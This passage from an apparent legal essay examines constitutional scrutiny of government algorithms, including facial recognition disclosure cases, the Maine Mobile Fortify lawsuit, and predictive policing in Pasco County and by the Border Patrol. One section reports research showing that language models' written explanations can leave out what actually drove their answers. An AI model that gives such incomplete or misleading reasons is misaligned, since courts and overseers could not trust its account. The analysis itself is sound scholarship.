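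The prosecutors argued that Arteaga was only speculating that the missing items would help him. The court answered that nobody could know without seeing them, and that the state bore the burden because the technology was novel and untested. It allowed the trial judge to protect any trade secrets with a confidentiality order or to review the material privately. But it did not find the software unreliable, and it let prosecutors keep the two witnesses' identifications.

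In June 2026 the state's highest court narrowed that decision in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case from Jersey City. An informant had recognized a man in street video recorded shortly before the shooting and given police his Instagram name. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a face-matching system. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and another search put pictures of him in the first five places. No witness had identified him as the gunman. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case.

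The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed list. Prosecutors must disclose which software they used, its known error rates, and who ran it and how, including which picture they searched with. To get the source code or other trade secrets, Miles must show a "particularized need". He had not done so, and his lawyer admitted not knowing whether the code would help. The court left him free to ask again with better evidence, such as the expert declaration that Arteaga had filed.

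EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the decision as requiring disclosure in criminal cases generally. The court was slightly more cautious, writing that this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases". The information may also be hard to obtain in this case, since the State Police said they had no record of a search request and the public defender's office found it unclear where the results had come from. A confidentiality order can't solve that problem. The court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors fail to produce what they must disclose.

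Both cases concerned a defendant's access to evidence, so neither court asked whether the police had needed to use facial recognition. Under strict scrutiny, a city would have to prove that its program was narrowly tailored even if no one asked for the source code, and the vendor's secrecy would not excuse a lack of proof. A Dutch court reasoned similarly under a different test when it ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check the system.

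### Whether test results can replace reasons

A model may be too complex for anyone to explain, even with full access to it. The government might then offer test results, which show how often the model is right but not why it reached any particular conclusion.

Legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr largely accept this approach. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish between letting the public see inside the government and giving adequate reasons for what the government does. They argue that an agency can give adequate reasons by stating what it designed a model to do and showing through tests that the model does it. The agency would not always have to publish the code or explain each result in detail.

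A court can assess much of narrow tailoring without knowing how a program works. For example, it can compare how many people a face recognition program scans, wrongly flags and correctly finds without knowing how the program compares faces. Courts also accept testimony from witnesses who recognize a face but can't fully explain how they do it.

Katherine Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that having to explain a rule disciplines the people who write it and helps others notice its mistakes. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation as well as test results, which show only how well a model predicts the outcome its designers chose. A policing model could predict arrests very accurately, for example, even if arrests were a poor measure of crime.

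Average accuracy also does little to show whether a system made a mistake about a particular person. The Texas court separated the question of whether a teacher's score was correctly calculated from whether such scores measure good teaching. Even if the scores generally measure good teaching, a system could attach another class's results to a teacher's name. If 98 percent of a fraud program's flags are correct, a claimant whose payments have stopped still needs to see her own data to find out whether she is in the other 2 percent.

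Ashley Deeks argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should decide case by case what kind of explanation to require. A defendant may need to know which facts would have changed his score, while a judge reviewing a whole program may need to know how it treats thousands of people.

Aziz Huq puts less weight on individual explanations. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decisions can be opaque too, and he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision rather than a human one. In *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020), he favors regulating and challenging systems as a whole over correcting errors one person at a time. That would fit strict scrutiny, where the number of people a program burdens matters, but it would do less for a claimant who urgently needs her payments restored.

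How far test results can replace reasons depends on what the government has to prove. Accuracy figures can support a claim that a program is narrowly tailored, but they can't show that it ignores people's opinions. In the airport example, an expert could test for that by creating pairs of records that differ only in one post criticizing the government and comparing their scores. If the post consistently raised the score, the protester would have strong evidence that her speech affected her score, even if nobody could explain the model's calculations. The expert would need access to the working system but not its source code, so a judge might be more willing to order that access.

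### When a model writes out its reasons

Language models seem to offer an easier solution because they can write out their reasons, but those reasons may be incomplete. For example, a model that screens visa holders' posts could produce a paragraph explaining why it flagged a post, and the agency could give that paragraph to a court. The paragraph is itself an output of the model, and it may leave out something that influenced the flag.

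In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to pick the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. So if a model's written reasons never mention a person's political opinions, that is only weak evidence that those opinions didn't affect its answer.

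That experiment used older models and artificial questions, so it does not show how often a model used for visas or benefits would give misleading reasons. Agencies should still keep what their models write, because even incomplete reasons give a challenger something to test. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists investigating incidents as one purpose of oversight. A lawsuit over a wrongful flag is one such investigation, and it would be much easier if the agency had also saved the model version and the instructions the model received.

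A court could then have an expert check the written reasons against the model's behavior. Suppose the written reason for flagging a post is that it contains a threat, but the post also criticizes immigration enforcement. The expert could remove the criticism, leave the supposed threat in place and run the model many times, since its output may vary. If most of the flags disappeared, the government would have trouble proving that its program targeted only threats.

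## Facial recognition at protests

Federal immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces, and people who film those agents at work have sued over the records they believe the agents keep. One of these cases, *Hilton v. Mullin*, is in federal court in Maine. The judge has ruled on a request for emergency relief and agents have since testified, so it is a good case for applying the whole test to a real deployment. The case has one large gap, because the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded at a March 2026 hearing that they did not know whether agents had run the app on their clients.

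### How Mobile Fortify works

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using the app in May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app searches about 200 million images in several government databases. DHS keeps every photograph and the location of the encounter for 15 years, so a picture from a January 2026 demonstration would stay on file until 2041. Judge John Woodcock's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 2026) repeats these details from the plaintiffs' complaint, whose facts he took as true for the purposes of the motion.

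DHS has said that Mobile Fortify does not scrape social media or rely on publicly available data, according to NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026). The complaint alleges that agents have other tools that do. Outside Maine, ICE has used Clearview AI, which has billions of images copied from websites. A second phone app, Mobile Companion, reads license plates and can return the owner's address, associates and social media activity. Many observers arrive by car, so banning only face scanning might not keep them anonymous.

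A match from Mobile Fortify means less than one from London's police cameras, which search only for people on a watchlist. Mobile Fortify's 200 million images can't all show wanted people, so the agent may learn from a match only the name of an ordinary resident whose picture the government already had.

The gallery is also so large that the app would produce a false match about once in every 25 scans, even at the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one false match for every five billion comparisons. The real rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the threshold and the quality of the agent's photo.

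### The encounters in Maine

In late January 2026, DHS sent agents to the Portland area for what it called Operation Catch of the Day, with a list of 1,400 people to arrest. On January 21, Elinor Hilton parked several rows away from an arrest in a Home Depot parking lot, got out and began filming. Agents filmed her too, one of them from about six inches away. When they told her not to come closer, she obeyed. One agent said that if she kept "coming to things like this" she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist, and that agents would come to her house that night.

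Two days later, Colleen Fagan filmed agents from several car lengths away at an apartment complex, and nobody told her she was in the way. One agent appeared to film her face, and another appeared to record her license plate. When she asked why, the second agent said "we have a nice little database" and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

Hilton and Fagan sued on February 23. They want to represent everyone who peacefully observes or records immigration operations in Maine and whose personal data agents collect for that reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* page, which uses the case's original name. Their lawyers set out four claims in Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026):

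- Collecting and keeping observers' data is retaliation for protected activity.
- The same policy chills speech without serving any compelling government interest.
- The threats were retaliation.
- The threats were viewpoint-based suppression of speech.

The second claim is the clearest route to strict scrutiny of the data collection, since retaliation claims have no tailoring step.

The government's lawyers called the agents' remarks "empty threats" that broke DHS policy, which forbids targeting people for exercising First Amendment rights. The policy also generally forbids keeping records of how US citizens exercise those rights, except records pertinent to authorized law enforcement. Officials searched the databases of ICE and its investigative branch and reported that neither woman was in them, but the lawyers were careful not to say that no database of protesters existed.

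### The March ruling

On March 23, Judge Woodcock refused emergency relief because the plaintiffs had not shown that a watchlist existed, that their data was on it, or that agents were following an unwritten policy. He called the sworn statements from two observers detailed and credible. In a Los Angeles case about federal agents' use of force, another judge had inferred an unwritten policy from nearly 50 sworn statements by journalists, legal observers and protesters.

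That left the possibility that a few agents had broken the rules. To get a court order covering future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that agents were likely to break them again. Supervisors had told the agents to stop making such threats. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the women had since passed up chances to observe agents, but the lawyers had not put that in the record.

Judge Woodcock also thought the order Hilton and Fagan wanted was too vague to enforce. It would have protected only the two of them, and their lawyers could not explain how agents would recognize them. Agents could use a facial recognition app, but that would mean collecting the biometric data the order was meant to stop them from collecting.

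The ruling leaves largely open whether the data collection is constitutional. The judge wrote that he was not condoning what the videos showed, and that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maine, firmly protects the right to film officers in public. He did not decide whether a scan burdens speech or what government interest it might serve.

### What discovery turned up

In April the plaintiffs added Carlyn Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, to the case. They then obtained documents and questioned agents, but only from two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. The *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law*, filed on October 2, argues that the government's account in March was wrong.

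By their account, an agent who phoned Williams to warn her about a terrorism watchlist also made an entry about her in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and Pantos because of it. The agent tried and failed to make a similar entry for Hilton, and he labeled other observers at the scene "professional protestors". When one team reported that observers were following it, the operation's command center answered "Take em home", meaning that agents should drive to the observers' houses. A witness for DHS testified that agents who do this are acting within their authority, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

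This is one side's reading of partly redacted evidence, but if the plaintiffs describe the testimony accurately, the "few agents" explanation becomes hard to maintain. The testimony addresses the main weakness Judge Woodcock found in March.

The plaintiffs have also changed their requests. The new motion asks the judge to have the records about Williams archived, to bar officials from using data collected because of protected activity against any of the four, and to forbid the watchlist threats and the drives to their homes. It also asks that agents in Maine receive a copy of the decision. The bar on using the data is easier to obey than the order the plaintiffs sought in March, because an official looking up a name in a database knows who the person is. But the requested orders would not forbid agents to scan faces, so the judge could grant the motion without deciding whether Mobile Fortify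 is legal.

The government has moved to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs filed their last brief on their motion for an injunction on October 16, and Protect Democracy's list of filings showed no ruling as of November 23. Outsiders can't fully assess either motion because much of the material filed with them is sealed or heavily redacted, as are most of the government's reasons for the secrecy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026) describes the newspaper's October 23 request to open the records.

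The plaintiffs, too, withheld some documents in discovery, invoking the First Amendment. The government included a list of participants in a chat among the exhibits to its objection. A magistrate judge let three people outside the case give statements under pseudonyms. People who sue over government lists of observers may therefore have to resist discovery requests that would give the government such a list.

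### Official denials and other lawsuits

Much of the public argument has been about whether a "domestic terrorist database" exists. Todd Lyons, then acting head of ICE, told Congress that it does not. But in an April 21 letter to members of Congress, he also described data collected on protesters as "an official government record", according to NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026). Civil liberties experts told NPR that this was the clearest acknowledgment yet that immigration officials may routinely keep information on people they do not arrest.

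Both statements could be true. MeriTalk's *Senate report questions ICE data collection practices* describes a report in which Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, raises the concern that officials could use their existing databases and face recognition to monitor protesters. The constitutional question should depend on why an agent made a protester's entry and what happens to the person afterward, not on whether the entry is in a special list or a general one.

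Other plaintiffs may supply the evidence of a wider practice that was missing in March. In September 2026 the advocacy group Common Cause sued over surveillance of observers across the country and described seven members' encounters with federal officers, according to NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), in the California case over an alleged secret DHS policy, argues that the government rescinded rules that had limited surveillance of protesters, including a 2023 directive on facial recognition.

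Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in federal court in January 2026 over several practices from the Chicago immigration operation, including agents' use of the Mobile Fortify app (*Illinois v. DHS*). They said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times and argued that DHS had no legal authority to collect biometric data this way. A judge who agreed could stop the scans without choosing a level of scrutiny.

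### Whether agents chose people for what they were doing

In Maine, the level of review should depend mainly on why agents pointed their phones at these people. An agent using a handheld app chooses each face, so lawyers can ask the agent why.

The plaintiffs have good evidence on this point. Hilton's agent tied the watchlist to her coming to "things like this", and the label "professional protestors" describes a political activity, not a crime. The government's best evidence is the briefing before the operation. A supervisor told agents to let the public exercise First Amendment rights, but to expect interference from some people. The instruction in an email was to give anyone who interfered one warning and then arrest them. If agents recorded only people they honestly thought were interfering, they scanned those people because of their conduct, and strict scrutiny would be much harder for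 the plaintiffs to get.

Discovery could test the two explanations, because each implies a different pattern in whom agents recorded. If interference was the reason, agents would have recorded people who blocked cars or ignored orders, including supporters of the operation, and mostly left alone those who filmed from a distance. Hilton's and Fagan's accounts fit this explanation poorly, since one obeyed every order and the other received none. But two encounters are too few to settle the question, and the plaintiffs' claim that DHS discriminates by viewpoint would be stronger if they could show that agents ignored supporters who were filming.

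In a middle case, an agency might tell agents to scan everyone within 50 feet of an arrest, whatever they are doing. Most of the people scanned at a tense arrest would be observers, but because the rule would not refer to observing, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

### How much surveillance reduces protest

Showing that data collection chills speech at protests requires evidence that it keeps people away. Research supports the general idea, but none of the studies below measures how face scans affect American protesters.

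A 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body, asked just over 1,000 Londoners about live facial recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38 percent said they would stay away from events where the police used it. But people often don't do what they say they would in surveys, and "events" could include concerts as well as protests.

Jonathon Penney's 2016 study tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics over 32 months spanning the June 2013 revelations about National Security Agency surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method of counting. This is a large effect, given that most readers had no reason to think the surveillance was aimed at them. The effect of facial recognition on protest attendance may be smaller, because reading an article in private is easier to give up than a march planned with friends.

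*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, is the study closest to the question. It linked records of local unrest in China to police purchases of facial recognition. Officials buy more cameras where they expect trouble, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather but not what the police bought earlier. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The design is strong, but people who protest in China risk punishments that Americans generally do not, so the size of the effect should be different in the United States.

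Americans have kept protesting, and there were large protests in Minneapolis and elsewhere around the time of the Maine operation. This doesn't disprove a chilling effect, because anger can bring out new protesters to replace those who stay home. A court that looked only at crowd size would miss a change in who felt safe enough to join.

The plaintiffs do not need a national estimate. After *First Choice*, statements from people who changed their behavior should be strong evidence, and by October the four plaintiffs had them. Williams and Pantos said they had stopped observing entirely, while Hilton and Fagan had cut back or taken precautions. But agents had also threatened them, stopped two of them at the border and, in June, led Hilton to the address on her driver's license, and any of these would frighten people more than a photograph. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case against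 the data collection itself if they found observers who stayed home after agents photographed them without threatening them.

### The interest and the narrower ways of serving it

If strict scrutiny applies, the government will have to name the interest that recording observers serves. That will be hard, because its lawyers took the position in March that it has no policy of recording them. The most plausible interest is the safety of agents. In a statement that LAist published, an official said that the government monitors and investigates threats, assaults and obstruction of its officers. Preventing assaults on officers is surely a compelling interest, and stopping people from physically blocking an arrest may be one, but discouraging people from filming is not even a legitimate interest.

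The next question is whether agents could protect themselves just as well if they made fewer scans or stored them for less time. Fagan's account of her encounter helps answer this, assuming the agent was using Mobile Fortify.

| Rule for agents | Effect on Fagan | What agents would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Scan anyone and keep the picture for 15 years | Agents learn her name and keep a record until 2041 | Nothing |
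| Scan anyone, but delete the result at once unless the person is wanted | Agents learn her name but keep no record | A history of who turns up repeatedly |
| Scan only people they reasonably suspect of a crime | No scan | Spotting a wanted person who is standing quietly |
| Record ordinary video and search a face only after a crime | Agents keep footage but do not learn her name | Identifying an attacker on the spot |

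Scanning only suspects seems to fit the interest in officer safety best. It would let agents identify anyone who shoves them, follows an officer home or refuses to move out of the way. It also matches the law on filming, under which an officer may act if he can reasonably conclude that the filming itself is interfering with his work. Agents would lose the chance to discover that a quiet bystander is a fugitive, but they were in that parking lot only to make an arrest.

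Deleting nonmatches, the usual safeguard for crowd cameras, would do little here because the gallery is so broad that many innocent people will match. The rule would have to require deleting the data of everyone who is not wanted. The plaintiffs would still object, because they told Judge Woodcock that the collection itself violates the First Amendment, whether or not the data ends up in a database. But immediate deletion would weaken their claim considerably, because an observer would have less reason to fear the next border crossing.

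The 15-year storage period is the hardest feature to defend. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge someone with a federal crime, but DHS keeps an observer's picture for three times that long. There may be a reason to keep travelers' photographs for 15 years, but the government would need a separate reason to keep the picture of someone who broke no law.

The government could answer that threats build up over time. A person who follows agents' cars on ten different mornings may be planning something, and agents could not tell from any single morning. This is a serious argument for keeping some kind of record. To satisfy strict scrutiny, the government would need to show cases in which old scans of people who were not suspects had helped prevent an attack. California could not produce similar evidence in *Bonta*.

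### Sharing what agents collect

The same disclosure cases may limit how the government uses protest records it already holds. Valeska's 2021 article on protest surveillance argues that the First Amendment restricts the government's power to publish information that identifies protesters, even if the police gathered it lawfully. The argument extends *NAACP v. Alabama*, because exposure can lead to reprisals whether the government identified people through a subpoena or a camera. On this view, a police department that posts a gallery of marchers' faces should have to show that the posting closely fits an important aim.

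The argument avoids a weakness in most challenges to surveillance, because a protester doesn't have to claim that her face was secret on a public street. She only has to claim that publishing her name next to it causes a new harm. Government lawyers would reply that she had already shown her face to everyone present, but publication could also identify her to people who weren't there, including most of her future employers.

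Valeska's argument fits the Maine case only in part, because the plaintiffs do not say that DHS published their names. They complain that officials passed records to other officials, such as the border officers who detained Williams and Pantos. *Bonta* helps extend the argument to sharing within government, because the Court required narrow tailoring even though California was supposed to keep its donor forms confidential. Sharing a name with an officer who can detain the person also does more harm than most publicity. A judge could therefore let agents keep a record for one investigation but require a separate justification before they send it to border officers.

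### Finding a violent offender afterward

Strict scrutiny does not rule out facial recognition at protests, and the best case for using it is to identify a suspect in a recorded crime. Suppose someone in a crowd hits an officer with a metal bar and runs. Video shows his face clearly, but no witness knows his name, so the police search for a match to that one face. They have a specific and compelling interest in identifying him. They are searching for him because they suspect him of the assault, not because of his opinions, and they leave everyone else in the crowd unidentified.

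After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the FBI ran a face search for a man filmed pushing a barricade into police officers, one of whom suffered a concussion. The search led agents to pictures of him on his girlfriend's Instagram page, and they then confirmed his identity by other means. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that six agencies had used facial recognition on images from the unrest and protests of the summer of 2020. All six said they had searched for people suspected of breaking the law.

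Such searches also protect protesters. If someone stabs a marcher, the marcher needs the police to find the attacker, and searching for that one face is less intrusive than rounding up everyone who was nearby. A ban would also make detectives rely more on eyewitnesses and tips from the public, who also make mistakes. These are strong reasons to treat a search after a violent crime differently from the routine recording of observers. Such a search should pass strict scrutiny in most cases, if a court applied that test at all.

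The limit works only if officials are honest about what counts as violence. In August 2020, New York police used facial recognition while looking for Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organizer whom they accused of assault for shouting through a megaphone near an officer's ear. Dozens of officers then surrounded his apartment building. A rule allowing searches for "assault" would have permitted this search, but a rule requiring video of a serious physical attack and a supervisor's prior approval probably would not have.

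## Predictive policing

Police run a face search after an assault to find someone who has already committed a crime. In predictive policing, they try to forecast crimes, which can affect many people who have done nothing that would justify an arrest. Whether those people can get strict scrutiny depends on what the police do with the forecast.

If a department sends more patrol cars to a block with a high risk score, residents have almost no constitutional claim, because nobody has a right to fewer police on a public street. If an officer uses a forecast to choose which driver to stop, the Fourth Amendment applies, but officers can easily satisfy it in traffic stops. Strict scrutiny may apply when officers repeatedly visit a named person's home and make life hard for the family. Deputies in Pasco County, Florida, did this for years, and four residents challenged it in *Taylor v. Nocco*.

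### How Pasco County scored people

From 2013 to 2022 the Pasco County Sheriff's Office, near Tampa, ran a program called Intelligence-Led Policing. The office kept a list of "prolific offenders" whom it expected to keep committing crimes. The *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) describes how staff chose people for the list by adding up points, a method the office called an algorithm. People got points for arrests, even without a conviction, and for crimes that deputies suspected them of but never charged them with. They could also get points for appearing in a police report as a witness, a victim or the person who reported the crime.

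The office put more weight on how often people offended than on how many charges they faced. Someone suspected of several small thefts in a few months could therefore outrank someone with a long record of serious crimes. The office also aimed for a set number of names, so if the county had few serious offenders, the list would include more minor ones. This target would be hard to defend as narrow tailoring because it did not depend on how many people were dangerous.

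The office also used school and child welfare records to look for children at risk of becoming criminals. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program* reports that one D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of certain crimes was enough to flag a pupil as "at risk".

According to the complaint, the office never told people that it was considering them for the list and gave them no way to get off it. Southern Legal Counsel, which sued for documents about the program, says a state appeals court ruled that the office had broken Florida's public records law by withholding them.

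### What deputies did

Under the program's manual, deputies were to see each listed person at least once every three months and offer them a choice between giving up crime and "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". In practice, deputies often visited far more frequently. The Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the program in 2020, counted more than 12,500 checks over five years.

Dalanea Taylor had gone to prison at 15 for car thefts and other property crimes. After her release at 17, she said, deputies visited for more than three years, sometimes every other day, although she had stayed out of trouble. The other three plaintiffs were parents of listed sons:

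- Tammy Heilman said deputies came as often as several times a day and fined her $2,500 for keeping chickens.
- Darlene Deegan said they fined her $3,000 over tall grass, missing house numbers and building materials. Her son had become addicted to opioids after an accident and committed nonviolent crimes to pay for drugs.
- Robert Jones said they arrested him repeatedly, without ever getting a conviction, until he moved his family to a hotel in the middle of the night. He said a deputy explained one arrest this way: "we couldn't get the kids, so we arrested the dad."

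The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, found support for these accounts in the office's files. One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to "get them to move away or go to prison", according to the Institute for Justice (2025). Another deputy boasted in a performance review of giving a mother so many citations that she was evicted.

The sheriff, Chris Nocco, replied that the plaintiffs had picked a handful of bad encounters out of hundreds. The evidence partly supported him. Deputies had often come because someone had reported a crime, sometimes by one family member against another, and Deegan had once called them about her own son.

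### Why only the family claim had a tailoring test

The plaintiffs brought five claims, and Judge Steven Merryday used a different test for each. He dismissed the equal protection claim in 2022 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Taylor v. Nocco*) and ruled on the other four in 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*).

| Claim | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
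| Fourth Amendment: unreasonable visits | Did deputies do more than an ordinary visitor may, and could residents end the visit? | Left for trial |
| First Amendment: family association | Did deputies directly and substantially interfere with family life? If so, was that narrowly tailored to a compelling interest? | Left for trial for the three parents |
| Procedural due process: no notice or hearing | Did the program take away a liberty, and what had deputies told people? | Left for trial |
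| Substantive due process: punishment for another person's crimes | Did deputies violate a deeply rooted right or shock the conscience? | Sheriff won |
| Equal protection: selective enforcement | Did the families belong to a protected class, or was a fundamental right at stake? | Sheriff won |

The parents based their association claim on the right to maintain close personal relationships, especially within a family. This right differs from the one in *NAACP v. Alabama*, which protects people who join together to express their views. The parents argued that deputies had punished them for living with their sons. If they proved this at trial, the sheriff would have to justify his deputies' actions.

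The court could not ask that question under the other claims. Police need only a legitimate purpose to knock on a door and talk to whoever answers, so under the Fourth Amendment the sheriff did not have to show that the visits were necessary. Procedural due process concerns what notice or hearing people should have had, not whether the office should have had a list at all. The plaintiffs proposed a broader right not to be punished for someone else's crimes, but Judge Merryday found that they had not defined it carefully or distinguished it from their association claim.

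Taylor, the only plaintiff whom the office had scored and put on the list, lost her association claim, so she could not use the tailoring test that was available to the parents of people on the list. She said that deputies' visits had forced her to leave a family friend's home where she was staying. The judge found that she had not shown substantial interference or that the friendship was enough like a family relationship.

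If the parents had proved interference, the sheriff would probably have lost because his methods were not narrowly tailored. Preventing burglaries and violence is a strong interest, but fining a mother for keeping chickens does very little to stop her son from stealing. The office said it was using focused deterrence, which means warning likely offenders about the consequences of crime. Elsewhere, such programs usually combine the warning with offers of help, such as drug treatment or a job. Treatment for Deegan's son would have been a less burdensome alternative, and perhaps more effective.

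### What the sheriff conceded

The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before a three-week trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), he accepted a statement about the visits under each of three rights:

- Under the Fourth Amendment, deputies had gone beyond what an ordinary visitor may do, including by coming at night.
- Under the First Amendment, they had "directly and substantially interfered" with the plaintiffs' family associations.
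- Under the Due Process Clause, they had interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty.

The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund and had to pay their own lawyers. The sheriff promised not to return to a similar program of designating prolific offenders and making repeated visits without suspicion, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, calls this an admission of repeated constitutional violations. That goes somewhat further than the agreement, which also records that the sheriff denies liability and that the judge had found the written policies constitutional on their face. The First Amendment statement uses almost the same words as the judge's test for a burden, so the sheriff conceded that deputies had burdened family life, but not that they lacked a good enough reason. The case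 ended with the agreement, and no court decided whether the program was narrowly tailored.

### Drivers chosen by the Border Patrol

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyze financial activity and other data to find people worth searching. The teams pass names to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. 404 Media identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, one based in Spokane and the other in Laredo, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

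The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* centers on Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. A Border Patrol analyst had noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and told the Montana Highway Patrol. A sergeant then stopped Olson, giving an obstructed license plate as the reason. Officers charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. According to the article, Olson was taking marijuana products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California.

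Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told 404 Media that its analysis helps identify threats and complies with the law and privacy protections. It would not discuss its data sources, methods or targeting criteria. In October, EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* noted that the agency still had not said how it got the financial records.

The Border Patrol also monitors millions of drivers nationwide with license plate cameras, according to the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (PBS News, 2025). It uses an algorithm to flag cars based on where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Residents of Southern California have noticed new cameras that appear to belong to the agency, according to The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer.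 Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026).

Someone in Olson's position would have trouble getting a court to examine the forecast. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the car, whatever the officer's real motive. If Olson's plate was obstructed, the stop would be lawful even if the financial analysis was worthless. The forecast would matter more if officers cited it as their reason for holding a driver longer than a traffic ticket requires. Challenging how the agency got the records would also be difficult, because the third-party doctrine generally covers bank records, though *Chatrie* may have weakened that doctrine.

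A driver would need a different claim to trigger strict scrutiny. She would have a good one if the analysts had flagged her donations to a mosque or a protest group, but these accounts don't show that they do this. She might also invoke the right to travel between states, which led to strict scrutiny in *Shapiro*. That argument seems weaker, because a roadside stop only delays a trip, whereas the states in *Shapiro* had denied benefits to people who had recently moved there.

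Olson's case does not show how accurate the forecasts are. Officers did find marijuana, but we don't know how many other drivers they stopped at the Border Patrol's suggestion and let go. A driver who gets only a warning about a license plate never receives the documents that Olson did, so stops where officers find nothing are the least likely to become known.

### Whether forecasts work

Most of the public evidence comes from older systems and is mixed. The most favorable study is a randomized trial that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, they randomly chose each day whether patrols used an algorithm's map or a police analyst's. The algorithm's map predicted about twice as much crime as the analyst's. Patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by about 7 percent on average, while the analyst's map produced no statistically significant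 reduction. Two of the researchers had helped found PredPol, the company that sold the software.

In a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organization RAND compared three police districts that used forecasts of property crime with three that did not. After seven months, it found no statistically significant difference in crime. The trial was small, and the districts did not all follow the plan, so the result may reflect how the police used the forecasts more than the forecasts themselves.

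A later experiment in Philadelphia, published in 2021, suggests that the effect on crime depends on how police respond to the predictions. Property crime in the predicted areas was about 31 percent lower than expected when officers patrolled in marked cars, but unmarked cars made no meaningful difference. The 31 percent reduction was not statistically significant because these small areas had too few crimes.

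Forecasts about people have a weaker record. In 2013 Chicago's police made a Strategic Subject List of 426 people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence. RAND researchers found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to find suspects. Three of the 405 people murdered in the city over the following year were on the list.

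Three deaths among 426 people is a rate more than 40 times the city's overall murder rate. The list identified people in unusual danger but missed more than 99 percent of the victims. An agency could truthfully call the people on such a list high risk even though policing them would prevent very few murders.

In 2023, The Markup and Wired examined software from the same company, by then called Geolitica. They found that of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018, fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. Deterrence is unlikely to explain the low rate, because a police captain said the department had hardly used the predictions.

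The Plainfield figure sounds worse than the Los Angeles results partly because they measure different things. A crime is unlikely in any one small area during a single shift, so even a useful forecast will usually be wrong. A fair test would compare the predictions with the areas officers would have chosen without them. But the low success rate matters a great deal if officers treat everyone in a predicted area as a suspect.

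Chicago retired its list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Newer models may do much better, so a court should not assume that a system bought in 2026 fails because these did, but it should ask for the same kinds of evidence about the new system. CBP's public statement about its targeting teams includes no accuracy figures.

### A weak forecast and an accurate one

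A program like Chicago's 2013 list would probably fail strict scrutiny because that list had no measurable effect on the violence it was supposed to prevent. A judge would not need to look for a less burdensome alternative. A list like Pasco County's would probably fail for the same reason unless the sheriff could show that visits to listed people reduced crime more than ordinary police work would have.

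An accurate forecast is harder to judge. Chicago later improved its model, and John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, wrote in 2016 that about 29 percent of the 400 people the model ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is an impressive result for such a rare event, but about 71 percent were not involved, and some of those who were involved were victims.

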